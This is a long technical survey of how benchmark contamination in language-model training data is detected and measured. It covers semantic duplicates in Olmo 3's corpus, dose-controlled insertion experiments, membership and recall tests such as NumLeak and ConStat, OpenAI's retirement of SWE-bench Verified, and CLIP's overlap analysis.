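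The pairs that Spiesberger and colleagues judged show that a cutoff on similarity alone would be unreliable. Fewer than 1% of pairs with a cosine similarity below about 0.35 were semantic duplicates. The share rose steeply between 0.4 and 0.7 and reached 60–85% above 0.8. A filter that deleted everything above 0.8 would therefore remove some harmless text and miss the many duplicates that score lower. They suggest 0.5 to 0.6 as a practical threshold, which catches more duplicates but also produces more false positives.

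### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's training data

Spiesberger and colleagues searched for duplicates of four benchmarks: MBPP; CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems; ZebraLogic; and MuSR, from which they used murder mysteries that the solver has to reason through. The search had four steps:

1. They took a random 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining text and all the data from its later training stages, about 260 gigabytes in total, and turned each chunk of text into a vector.
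2. For each test problem and each of five training datasets, they found the 0.1% of chunks with the highest cosine similarity, and took either the closest 100 or a random 100 of them.
3. For MBPP and CodeForces, Gemini 3 Flash classified each pair. It counted a pair as duplicates if the two tasks were the same, if the training task included the test task, or if the training text supplied the insight that the test problem needed.
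4. A stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, checked the pairs that the first judge had flagged.

The researchers inspected the matches for the other two benchmarks by hand. They found no text like the MuSR mysteries, whose closest matches had a similarity of only about 0.4. For ZebraLogic, they found the exact copies described earlier and a few semantic duplicates. The exact copies were in the data for Olmo 3's last training stage, during which the model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9%. The researchers think the copies probably caused the rise, but ordinary improvement could explain some of it.

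To check the judge, they labelled 190 pairs themselves and ran the judge ten times on each. It recognised at least 96% of the pairs they had labelled as the same task. It did worse when the test problem was only a special case or a component of the training problem, missing 30.4% of such pairs for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP. For every kind of non-duplicate, it wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of pairs.

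By this method, every MBPP problem and 75.9% of CodeForces problems had at least one semantic duplicate among their 100 closest matches per dataset. Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have one. Counting only the single closest match lowered the CodeForces figure to 28.4%, so a shallower search would have found far less overlap.

Spiesberger and colleagues call these figures lower bounds, because the judge missed some duplicates and the search covered only 1% of the pretraining text. If a problem has m duplicates in the full text, a 1% sample contains at least one with probability 1 − 0.99^m. This probability reaches 50% only when m is about 69, so most problems with a handful of duplicates would appear to have none.

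False alarms, however, can inflate the share of problems with duplicates, especially since one duplicate in 100 matches is enough for a problem to count. The judge accepted 4.5% of the unrelated MBPP pairs in the hand-labelled set. At that rate, and with independent errors, it would flag at least one of 100 unrelated texts 99% of the time. The second judge should have removed many of these errors, but the hand check seems to cover only the first judge. The CodeForces figure is more reliable because the first judge accepted none of the unrelated pairs there. Duplicates of MBPP problems are certainly common, since the judge accepted about 40% of the randomly drawn matches, far more than such errors could produce, but it is less certain that every problem has one.

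The figures also depend on a broad definition of a duplicate. When the researchers sorted a sample of the confirmed pairs by type, the largest group, with 63.2% of the CodeForces pairs and 42.9% of the MBPP pairs, consisted of problems that are stated differently but solved by the same algorithm. Close paraphrases in the same language made up only 9.9% and 19.3%. In one MBPP pair, the test problem is to find the largest difference between the counts of 0s and 1s in any stretch of a binary string, and the training text contains a method for finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum. A programmer has to notice that this method also solves the test problem, and many people would call that generalisation. Another task, computing the volume of a sphere, is so common that a large code corpus would almost certainly include it. The duplicate found for that task is a function in another programming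 language that divides 4 by 3 as whole numbers, gets 1, and so returns the wrong volume.

Most of these pairs share little text, which explains why standard filters fail on them. Spiesberger and colleagues rebuilt several published filters and ran them on the confirmed pairs:

| Filter | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| 50-character substrings, as for GPT-4 | 6.52% | 0.27% |
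| 13-word runs, as for GPT-3 | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| MinHash (J ≥ 0.8) with 13-word runs | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| All filters tested, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

No single filter removed more than about 6.5%. The comparison somewhat understates what the filters can catch, because Olmo's developers had already cleaned the corpus. But the gap is too large for the earlier cleaning to be the main cause. It also fits the results of Xu and colleagues, whose substring search marked at most 1.4% of MBPP problems as dirty in any of their corpora.

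Searching by meaning takes a lot of compute because a language model has to judge every candidate pair. To reduce this, Spiesberger and colleagues trained two smaller open models on the judge's labels. These models found 89% of the MBPP duplicates and 84% of the CodeForces duplicates in a held-out set, and about 97% of the pairs they flagged were duplicates. The percentages measure agreement with the judge, so the smaller models may reproduce its mistakes.

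### What training on duplicates does to scores

Finding duplicates does not show that they raised a model's score. To test that, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 further on duplicates of half of each benchmark's items, then tested it on the original items from both halves. They used exact copies in some runs and artificial semantic duplicates in others. For MuSR, they regenerated each mystery from its underlying tree of clues, sometimes after changing clues that did not affect the answer. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the reasoning used in training. They also tested each model on a related benchmark to see whether it had improved at such problems in general.

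| Benchmark and training data | Duplicated half | Other half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR: no extra training | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| MuSR: exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| MuSR: semantic duplicates | 85.7–87.5% | 86.0–87.9% | 28.3–29.8% |
| ZebraLogic: no extra training | – | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| ZebraLogic: exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic: semantic duplicates | 28.0–39.2% | 28.4–36.8% | 49.3–50.7% |
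| MBPP: no extra training | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| MBPP: exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| MBPP: semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

Accuracy on the half of MuSR without duplicates in training rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, about as much as on the half with them. Accuracy on True Detective, another set of mysteries, stayed flat. The researchers call this pattern shallow generalisation, in which training on duplicates of some items helps with the rest of the benchmark but not with related benchmarks.

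True Detective is a weak control, though. Olmo 3 scored 28% on it, where random guessing gets about 24%, so the test may be too hard for an improvement to show. Accuracy after training on duplicates was also lower when the weaker GPT-4.1 mini wrote the reasoning (81–83% instead of 86–87%), so some of the gain probably came from imitating a better model's reasoning.

The results differed on ZebraLogic, where exact copies helped on both halves but semantic duplicates barely helped or did harm. Duplicates that combined shuffled clues, new categories (such as shapes for colours) and new wording did the most harm, lowering accuracy by almost nine points. The researchers suspect that these puzzles and their solutions differed too much from the originals. Many of the "unseen" puzzles had also been in Olmo 3's earlier training data, which makes the comparison harder to interpret, and the related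 benchmark, ARC-Challenge, tests science questions rather than logic.

The MBPP result contradicts the idea of shallow generalisation. Training on MBPP semantic duplicates raised accuracy on HumanEval, a different set of Python problems, from 55.3% to 67.0%, a bigger gain than on MBPP itself. The size of the gain is uncertain, because each score has a standard error of nearly four points. The duplicates were new solutions, each structurally different from the last and with a comment on every line, so training on them may have taught the model some programming. Exact copies, by contrast, helped mainly with the copied items.

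These experiments used concentrated doses, so the researchers ran another at a rate they considered natural. If 40% of the closest 0.1% of training texts are duplicates of a given MBPP problem, then about 0.4 × 0.001, or 4 in every 10,000 training texts, are duplicates of it. They mixed MuSR duplicates into 10,000 ordinary training examples at that rate, with four for each of 125 mysteries, and trained three base models for ten passes over the data. The table gives their accuracy on the other 125 mysteries:

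| Model | Ordinary data only | With semantic duplicates | With exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Semantic duplicates added 10 to 11 points in all three models, and each gain was statistically significant. In Olmo 3, the effect was absent after five passes, and the final gap is partly due to a six-point drop in the model trained on ordinary data. The two Qwen models are better evidence because they improved with ordinary data and more with the duplicates.

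The "natural" rate may not be typical, because it comes from MBPP, whose simple tasks have unusually many duplicates. The search found none for MuSR. The researchers also duplicated 125 mysteries at once, so 5% of all the training examples were murder mysteries of the same kind. One benchmark's format would rarely make up so much of a real corpus.

A duplicate of one mystery also doesn't duplicate any other. For the 125 mysteries in the table, the added data are new examples of the same kind, which is domain overlap. This is therefore the same kind of gain that Zhou and colleagues got from MMLU's practice questions.

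### Why similar texts gave no gain

Spiesberger and colleagues tested whether any text on a similar subject would have helped as much as the duplicates. They trained Olmo 3 on the corpus texts that were closest to each benchmark in cosine similarity but were not duplicates. Accuracy on MuSR was 66% before this training and 65–69% after it, and accuracy on MBPP went from 46.4% to 48.8%. Both changes were within the margin of error. On ZebraLogic, accuracy fell from 36.9% to 22.9%.

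This is probably because an embedding reflects a text's subject, vocabulary and format, while success on the test depends on the method of solution. Most of ZebraLogic's close neighbours were logic puzzles far easier than the benchmark's, so training on them may have taught the model to reason too little. Even the closest texts in a corpus can also be quite unlike the benchmark. MuSR's nearest neighbours had a similarity of about 0.4 and were not mysteries of the kind MuSR uses, which probably explains why they did not help.

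The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of duplication, because the artificial duplicates also matched the benchmark's format and included a strong model's reasoning. A cleaner test would use new problems that have the same format and reasoning from the same model but require a different method to solve. The result means that cosine similarity can help an auditor choose which texts to examine, but it is a poor estimate of how much those texts inflate a score.

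### Adding test items at known doses

Other researchers have added test items to pretraining data themselves, so they know exactly how often the model trained on each one. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, pooled questions from seven benchmarks, withheld 10,000 from training, and inserted others between 4 and 144 times each. They also removed near-duplicate questions, so that training on one would not reveal the answer to another. They measured the inflation in accuracy as the difference between accuracy on the inserted questions and accuracy on the withheld ones.

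Inflation grew with model size. When every model trained on 7 billion tokens, four copies added 5 points for a model with 124 million parameters and 20 points for one with 1.6 billion. Inflation shrank as the corpus grew. When the small model trained on twice the recommended 20 or so tokens per parameter, 12 copies added 18 points. At 15 times the recommended amount, the difference was no longer detectable.

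When model size and the amount of training text grow together, they have opposite effects on how much the copies raise accuracy. With the recommended amount of text for each size, four copies raised the small model's accuracy from 42.2% to 48.1% and the large one's from 52.1% to 67.6%. Many current models train on far more than the recommended amount, which Bordt and colleagues take as a reason to worry less about a few stray copies. They also inserted four copies partway through the training of OLMo-7B, an earlier open model. Accuracy rose by 17 points, but 87% of that gain disappeared after 13% of the remaining training.

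In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in larger models, which had 1 or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. The 8-billion-parameter models memorised test items from fewer copies, and training on the larger corpus weakened the effect. In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy raised accuracy on some benchmarks. When the researchers inserted the items only in the first quarter of training, the final model had forgotten them. Items inserted only in the last quarter were memorised more strongly than items spread throughout training.

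Zhou and colleagues added leaked test sets after pretraining and raised a model of 1.3 billion parameters to 75% on MMLU, above an uncontaminated model fifty times its size. The effect of timing helps to explain this result. It also makes the duplicates in Olmo 3's later training stages more worrying than the same number early in pretraining. Forgetting is not always complete, however. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated Bordt's experiment and found that 144 copies still had a significant effect after long further training. The smallest number of copies did too, but the numbers in between did not, which the researchers attributed to differences between the groups of questions.

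Problems that require a written solution seem to need more copies in the training data than multiple-choice questions do before scores rise. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, inserted MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems with solutions, up to 3,162 times into the training data of models with 34 to 344 million parameters. Scores stayed near the baseline with up to 10 copies and jumped at around 100. For the largest model, 100 copies made up about 2% of the training text, which is a large share for one test set. The memorised solutions were also easily disrupted, as raising the temperature setting to 1, which makes word choice more random, cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40.

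Training on even a single copy had an effect that the scores did not show. Schaeffer and colleagues measured how well each model predicted the text of the solutions, then extrapolated from the clean models to estimate how well one would do with unlimited computing power. Almost all the models trained on one or more copies predicted the solutions better than this estimate. An auditor who checks only accuracy can therefore miss contamination that could be detected by measuring how well the model predicts the text.

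These experiments found little or no benefit beyond the copied items, unlike Spiesberger's. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell to almost zero. Wei and colleagues found no consistent gain on items they had left out, and on WinoGrande, a common-sense test, accuracy on those items fell. Even training on paraphrases of MMLU questions did not help the model answer the originals.

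The models' abilities may account for much of the disagreement. Schaeffer's clean models solved at most 0.04% of the reworded problems, so they had no mathematical skill for the extra examples to improve, while Olmo 3 could already solve two thirds of the MuSR mysteries. The training data also differed. Spiesberger's models were trained on the duplicates last, with worked reasoning, and the duplicates made up 5% of the examples in the MuSR mixture. Wei's insertions, including books and biographies, made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus in total. Wei and colleagues suggest that a handful of test items in pretraining is too few for a model to learn the task. Inserting the same mysteries at several points in one capable model's training, with and without the reasoning, would show which of these differences matter.

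## Checking for overlap when the corpus is closed

When a corpus is closed, outsiders have to infer overlap from how the model behaves. They can measure how much probability it assigns to the test items, ask it for details that the prompt leaves out, or compare its scores on the original test and a fresh version. This evidence is indirect, because each result can have causes other than overlap.

### How predictable the test items are

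A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and it usually assigns higher probabilities to text it has trained on. Membership tests use this to judge whether a text was in the training data. One common test, Min-K% Prob, works as follows:

1. Run the text through the model and record the log-probability of every token.
2. Keep the 20% of tokens with the lowest values.
3. Average them. A high average counts as evidence that the model trained on the text.

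The test ignores the easy tokens because any model can predict common phrases. An odd name or number is more revealing.

But texts also differ in predictability for reasons unrelated to training. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) computed such scores for 429 statements and minutes from the committee that sets US interest rates. One of their models, OLMo 2, has an open corpus, so they could check the scores against it. The scores mostly reflected a document's period and type. Among documents of the same type and year, Min-K% did not separate those in the corpus from those outside it.

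Scores for single texts are noisy, so newer methods pool many of them. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three methods on 25 models:

- LLM Dataset Inference compares the suspected items with similar items that the model has certainly not trained on. It trains a simple classifier on several membership scores from part of each set, then runs a significance test on the rest.
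- Post-Hoc Dataset Inference is for auditors who have no such clean items. A small model writes artificial endings for the suspected texts, and these serve as the clean set. The method then tests whether membership scores help a classifier tell real endings from artificial ones, beyond what the wording alone reveals.
- CoDeC puts another item from the same dataset in front of each item and counts how often this lowers the item's probability. An example usually helps with an unfamiliar dataset, because it shows the format, but adds little if the model has already trained on the dataset.

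Only 201 of the 335 results (60%) were correct. The table shows two of the experiments and, for comparison, a rule that always answers "not trained". Pythia is a family of models trained on the Pile, an open corpus.

| Method | Pythia, samples of the Pile | OLMo 2, three benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | 28 of 32 | 12 of 18 |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | 12 of 32 | 13 of 15 (three could not run) |
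| CoDeC | 16 of 32 | 9 of 18 |
| Always "not trained" | 16 of 32 | 15 of 18 |

LLM Dataset Inference did well on the Pile, where the clean items came from the same source as the suspected ones. On OLMo 2, it flagged the training split of all three benchmarks and none of the test splits, at every model size, although OLMo 2 had trained on only one of those splits. Distribution shift is the likely cause of these errors. If a benchmark's test questions are slightly harder or longer than its training questions, a model will assign them lower probabilities even if it trained on neither, and the significance test cannot separate this difference from the effect of training.

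Post-Hoc Dataset Inference failed on the Pile because the samples were too small. With 2,000 documents per dataset, the small model generated such poor endings that a classifier could usually spot them from the wording alone. When Zarzecki and colleagues used endings from a generator trained on nearly all the data, correct results rose from 12 to 23 out of 32, but few benchmarks have that much text.

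CoDeC gave nearly the same score to the training and test splits of each Pile dataset. That makes it a poor test for copies, but it may be a useful rough indicator of domain overlap, since training on one split exposes a model to the kind of data in both.

### How small an overlap a test can detect

A negative result means little unless the test could have found a realistic amount of overlap. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, worked out how this depends on the size of the benchmark. Let m be the number of items, and let e be the difference between the average scores of trained and untrained items, divided by the standard deviation among untrained ones. If the auditor has plenty of comparable clean items and accepts a 5% rate of false alarms, the smallest share of trained items that the test will detect 80% of the time is about

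α = 2.486 / (e√m).

With 500 items and e = 0.5, the smallest leaked share that the test can reliably detect, α, is 0.22, or about 111 items. The test would miss a leak of 50 items about 70% of the time, and detecting a leak of 5% would take nearly 10,000 items. These figures are only a rough guide, because the formula proved unreliable in all nine cases when Shihab and colleagues ran tests at the sizes it recommended. Simulating the whole test in advance worked better. They also trained a small model on four copies each of 200 reading questions and found that exact copies left a stronger trace than paraphrases. The semantic duplicates that text filters miss are therefore also harder to detect from the model's behaviour.

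### Recall of values that the prompt does not supply

Many closed models do not reveal token probabilities, but an auditor can still ask them questions. Kotawala (2026), in *NumLeak*, tested recall of the Fama–French market excess return, a public monthly series that gives the return on US stocks minus the return on a risk-free investment. The main test had four steps:

1. Pick 40 months from the published series.
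2. Give the model only the name of the series and the month, with no search tools, and ask for the value.
3. Compare the answers with the published values.
4. Repeat the test with related series, invented series and recent months.

The leading models' answers correlated with the true returns at r = 0.92–0.99, according to the abstract of *NumLeak* on the website of ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference where a workshop accepted the paper. The full paper pools three runs for each of four models:

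| Model | Correlation (r) | Within 0.25 percentage points | Correct sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.99 | 60% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.97 | 35% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.94 | 48% | 89% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.57 | 12% | 73% |

Guessing is an unlikely explanation, given the controls. On five other series from the same library, no model came within 0.25 points of the true value more than 15% of the time. Answers have to be compared with true values because some models give numbers even for invented series. Five models from other companies did so in 295 of 300 cases, while the Anthropic models declined all 180 questions about these series.

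For 14 months in 2025 and 2026, near the end of the models' training data, Opus answered 57% of the questions and Sonnet 21%, with correlations still near 0.99. Kotawala takes this as a sign of memorisation, since the models either recalled the value or declined to answer. But Sonnet answered for only three of the months, too few for its correlation to mean much.

This kind of recall undermines backtests, in which researchers run a forecasting or trading method on past data and give it, at each date, only the information available at that time. If the method uses a language model trained on later text, the model's weights can contain later information even when the prompt does not. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes a test in which Llama-3.3-70B received only Kodak's name, its ticker symbol and the date 29 July 2020, and put the probability of a rise in the stock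 at about 0.9999. If a backtest added that day's headline to the prompt, a correct prediction would not show that the model had learned anything from the headline. The paper also warns that the model may still recall outcomes in subtler ways when names are removed from the prompt.

Kotawala tried to measure how far recall affects other outputs. Sonnet rated the mood of the stock market in each month from the date alone, and its ratings correlated with the true returns at r = 0.74. The correlation fell to 0.02 after Kotawala statistically removed the part of the ratings that the model's own recalled returns could predict. This drop doesn't establish that Sonnet used the recalled returns to produce its ratings, because they were almost identical to the true returns. With a recall correlation of 0.97, removing them would cut the 0.74 to about 0.06 even if the model had never used them. The date-only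 prompt is stronger evidence, because the ratings had to come from something the model had learned about those months.

Some apparent recall comes from general knowledge of a period. Arunkumar and colleagues gave models a date and asked whether US economic growth in that quarter was above or below 2%. Some of the models were trained only on text from before a fixed date, so they could not have learned the later answers. The study scored models by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen high-growth quarter a higher score than a randomly chosen low-growth one, so guessing gives 0.5. Models that could not have known most of the answers still reached up to 0.64, probably because high growth was more common in some periods than in others. Six of seven modern models did significantly better than models whose training always stopped before the quarter in question.

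Even real recall may improve a forecast only slightly. When Arunkumar and colleagues used the models' readings of central-bank text to estimate current GDP growth, later training data appeared to reduce the forecast error by a few percent. With 50 quarters of data, they could reliably detect only reductions of 8.8–13.1% or more.

A model's failure to recall data does not show that the data were absent from its training. Kotawala trained a small open model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, on an invented monthly series. After five mentions of each value, the model's written answers had almost no correlation with the true values (r = 0.04). But when Kotawala compared the probabilities the model assigned to candidate values, the true value ranked first 67% of the time, against 20% by chance. An auditor who could only read the written answers would have missed this evidence that the model had trained on the series.

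### A recall test for tables

Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, tested recall with multiple-choice questions about eight public datasets. Some questions hid a fifth of the columns in a row and asked the model to pick the missing values from five options. Others asked it to pick the real row from a set that also contained four altered versions. They preferred unusual rows, which are harder to guess, and repeated the questions on changed versions of each table, such as one with codes in place of column names and categories.

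Four datasets were flagged: Adult (census records), Credit (card defaults), Iris (flower measurements) and Titanic (passengers). All six models in the summary were flagged on Adult and Titanic, five on Credit and four on Iris. An older test, which asks a model to write out the next row of a table, had found nothing on Adult, where every model tested got 0 of 250 rows right.

Silvestri and colleagues counted a model as contaminated if it did significantly better than random guessing on the original table. The economic-growth test shows why this threshold is too easy to meet. A model that has learned from history books that first-class passengers paid higher fares could beat chance on the Titanic table without having trained on it. Accuracy fell when the researchers replaced names and values with codes, but the codes would also prevent a model from using general knowledge. They also compared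 the models with simple statistical guessers, and beating those is stronger evidence of contamination. They acknowledge that their test cannot show that a dataset was absent from training and does not measure how much overlap adds to a score.

### Comparing the test with a fresh version

In 2024, Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, in *ConStat*, proposed measuring inflation directly. They defined contamination by its effect: a model is contaminated if its score is higher than its performance on similar questions would predict. The similar questions can be rephrased test items, newly written items of the same kind, or another benchmark for the same task. Since the new questions may be easier or harder than the originals, the method uses other models to correct for difficulty:

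1. Score a varied group of reference models on both tests.
2. Rank their scores on each test separately, pair the lowest with the lowest and so on, and fit a smooth curve H through the pairs. H converts a score on the new test into the expected score on the original.
3. Score the suspected model M on both tests and compute δ = S_original(M) − H(S_new(M)), where S is the score.
4. Repeat the calculation many times with random resamples of the models and questions, to see whether δ could be due to chance.

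In the paper's illustration, a model scores 60% on the new test, which H converts to an expected 37% on the original. Its actual score on the original is 72%, so δ is 35 points.

Dekoninck and colleagues tested ConStat on 61 models they had trained on test questions or rephrased versions of them. With newly written questions, ConStat detected 98% of these models, compared with 71% for the best membership test, and its estimates closely matched the true score inflation (R² = 0.94). Rephrased questions revealed much less of the inflation, because the models could also answer many rephrased versions of the items they had memorised. Among the detected models trained on GSM8K, the estimated inflation was on average 2.28 times as large with new questions as with rephrased ones.

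They then tested models that were popular at the time. Using new questions, they estimated that Mistral-7B's GSM8K score was inflated by 8.3 points and Llama-3-70B's score on ARC, a science test, by 6.6 points. Yi-34B's scores on ARC and HellaSwag, a common-sense test, were each inflated by about 6 points, and the GSM8K scores of the three best 7-billion-parameter models on a public leaderboard by about 9.

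The estimate depends heavily on the choice of the new test. When Dekoninck and colleagues compared GSM8K with MathQA, another set of mathematics problems, the small model Phi-2's score appeared to be inflated by 36 points. They suspect that the format caused most of the gap, because GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning while MathQA allows only a single-token answer. Because δ is relative to other models, it also misses any inflation that all of them share.

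ConStat cannot detect domain overlap when the new questions come from the same domain as the benchmark. It then tests whether a score carries over to new questions of the same kind, but not whether the model would do well on an unfamiliar kind. For example, Olmo 3 improved as much on the MuSR mysteries without duplicates in its training data as on those with duplicates, so a comparison with new mysteries of the same kind would have shown no inflation.

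### How quickly a forecasting model adapts

Low error is weak evidence of overlap in forecasting, because smooth or strongly seasonal series are easy to predict. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *TSFMAudit*, instead trained the model briefly on the suspected dataset and watched how it changed. They reasoned that a model which had already learned from the data should improve quickly while its weights barely move. If ℓ₀ is the error before this training, ℓₜ the error after t passes through the data, and wₜ the distance the weights have moved, the model's efficiency is approximately

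aₜ = [(ℓ₀ − ℓₜ) / ℓ₀] / wₜ.

Suppose the error falls from 0.50 to 0.40, a drop of 20%, while the weights move by 2 units. The efficiency is then 0.20 / 2 = 0.1. An easy dataset could produce the same figure, so Li and colleagues also ran the procedure on four reference forecasters not pretrained on time series, such as a small network with random starting weights. A classifier then used the differences and ratios between the model's results and those of the references. To avoid false accusations, they set the threshold at the highest score among the calibration datasets they had labelled clean.

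Li and colleagues tested the method on six forecasting models and 137 datasets. The average of its detection rate and its rate of correctly cleared datasets was 0.603, where guessing gives 0.5. Its Matthews correlation, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection, was 0.125. Using the error alone gave 0.528 and 0.044. The method is better than its rivals but still a weak detector. The labels came from developers' documentation, and a dataset counted as clean if no official source listed it, so errors in the labels may account for some of the method's mistakes.

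They also applied the method to 50 datasets from the TIME benchmark, which they treated as certainly clean although some of the data were already public. The method classed 97.3% of the model–dataset pairs as clean. This shows that false alarms are rare, but not that the method can detect overlap, because a method that never flagged anything would have scored 100%.

### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

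SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 public Python projects. Each task gives a model a real bug report and the project's code from before the fix. Hidden tests then check the model's solution. OpenAI released it in 2024 as a cleaned version of an older benchmark, and it became a standard measure of coding ability. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and gave two reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

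One reason was faulty tests. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in about 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required details missing from the bug report, such as a particular function name, and others checked for unrequested features. These faults lower scores and are unrelated to overlap. If none of the 82 tasks could be solved fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

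The other reason was memorisation. The projects' code, fixes and release notes are public, and developers commonly train on such material. To check for recall, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every task for up to 15 turns, adapting its approach to their answers. A second model judged how much task-specific detail each answer revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. All three tested models reproduced some fixes or task descriptions. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the bug report and the exact change to the code. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word.

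The published example for GPT-5.2 is less convincing. The prompt already said the code should not query a database when the username is missing, and the fix was a short check for a missing username or password, which a good programmer might have guessed. OpenAI also did not publish the share of tasks each model could recall, or question the models in the same way about tasks too recent for them to have trained on.

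Memorisation and unfair tests can partly hide each other, because a model that remembers the original fix can pass a test that is unfair to other models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which added 6.2 points to its benchmark score. In one Django task, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. If that information came from the release notes, searching the corpus for copies of the bug report would not have found the leak.

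OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a temporary replacement. Under the same questioning, models recalled some of its material too, but less often, and none reproduced a complete fix.

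## Splitting the test set by how familiar each item is

Auditors can also estimate how many points overlap adds to a score by comparing the model's accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar items within the same test, which requires no retraining:

1. Give each test item a familiarity score, such as its similarity to the closest item in the training data.
2. Sort the items by that score and divide them into bins.
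3. Report the accuracy in each bin, and how many items it contains.

If bin b holds a share q_b of the items and the model's accuracy on them is a_b, the benchmark score is

Σ q_b a_b,

which extends the earlier formula from two groups of items to any number. Users can replace the shares q_b with those of their own cases to estimate the accuracy to expect there.

Familiar items may also be easier for unrelated reasons, so the differences between bins can overstate the effect of the training data.

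### CLIP's original overlap check

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, the paper that introduced CLIP, OpenAI's researchers used a simple version of the method with two bins. They ran a duplicate detector on 35 test datasets, inspected the closest matches by eye and set a threshold for each dataset. They put images above the threshold in an "Overlap" group and the rest in a "Clean" group, then subtracted the accuracy on the Clean images from the accuracy on the whole dataset.

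The detector found no overlap in nine datasets, and the median overlap was 2.2%. Overlap changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points on only seven datasets. The largest gain was 0.6 points, on Birdsnap, a set of bird photographs with 12.1% overlap. Country211, which asks where a photograph was taken, had the most overlap, at 21.5%, but gained only 0.2 points. The captions of the duplicates often left out the location, so CLIP often hadn't seen the correct answer in training.

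Some of this reassuring result is just arithmetic. If q is the share of overlapping images, then

accuracy on all images − accuracy on clean images = q × (accuracy on overlapping images − accuracy on clean images).

Overlapping images made up 12.1% of Birdsnap and raised CLIP's overall accuracy by 0.6 points, so CLIP was about 5 points more accurate on them than on the rest. At the median overlap of 2.2%, even a 20-point advantage would raise overall accuracy by only 0.44 points. The check is good evidence that copies added little to CLIP's scores. But it counted a sketch that merely resembled thousands of training sketches as clean, so it could not measure the effect of domain overlap.

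Researchers still use checks of this kind. *Aligning Forest and Trees in Images & Long Captions* (2026) describes a search that found 15 copies among 25,417 test images. Removing them changed the average scores of three models by at most 0.02 points, but removing only 0.06% of the images could hardly have changed the scores more.

Differences in difficulty can also distort the comparison. In Kinetics-700, a set of video clips, many of the "overlaps" were black frames between scenes, and CLIP's accuracy was about 20 points lower on the overlapping items than on the rest. Radford and colleagues acknowledged that such differences could hide a real benefit from training on the overlapping items. For example, if those items are harder, a model might get 50% of them right without training on them and 60% after. If it also gets 60% of the other items right, the comparison will show no inflation.

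Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, made this their main objection to OpenAI's analysis. They removed test images that resembled pictures in YFCC100M, a public photo collection, and tested CLIP again. Its accuracy fell on ImageNetV2, a newer test set collected in the same way as ImageNet's, and rose on Stylized ImageNet, a set of artificially altered pictures. They took this as a sign that overlap had helped on the natural images. However, removing similar images can also make the test easier or harder, so the objection applies to their own method too. CLIP's corpus contains only a filtered part of YFCC100M, so they may also have removed images that didn't resemble anything in CLIP's training data.

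### Similarity to the nearest training image

A graded score can pick up resemblance that falls short of copying. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, used nearest-neighbour similarity, which is the highest cosine similarity between a test item and any training item. If u_t is the vector of test image t and u_x the vector of a training image x, the score is

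s(t) = max over all x in the training data of cos(u_t, u_x).

They first counted near duplicates, which are images that differ only by small shifts or crops. Of the ImageNet-Sketch images, 3.1% (about 1,550) had near duplicates in LAION-400M, but only 0.04% (about 20) had them in ImageNet's training set. The pattern was reversed for ImageNet's validation images, where 0.14% had near duplicates in LAION-400M and 2.67% had them in ImageNet's training set.

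They then sorted the sketches by similarity to the nearest training image, in bins 0.05 wide, and tested a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M. The model classified 35% of the sketches correctly when the similarity was about 0.38, and up to 69% when it was close to 1.

The near duplicates alone explain little of the model's overall score of 49.4% on ImageNet-Sketch. If the model got 69% of them right, deleting them would have lowered its score by only 0.6 points, to about 48.8%. The 34-point range across the bins is much larger, so resemblance short of copying could matter far more than copies do.

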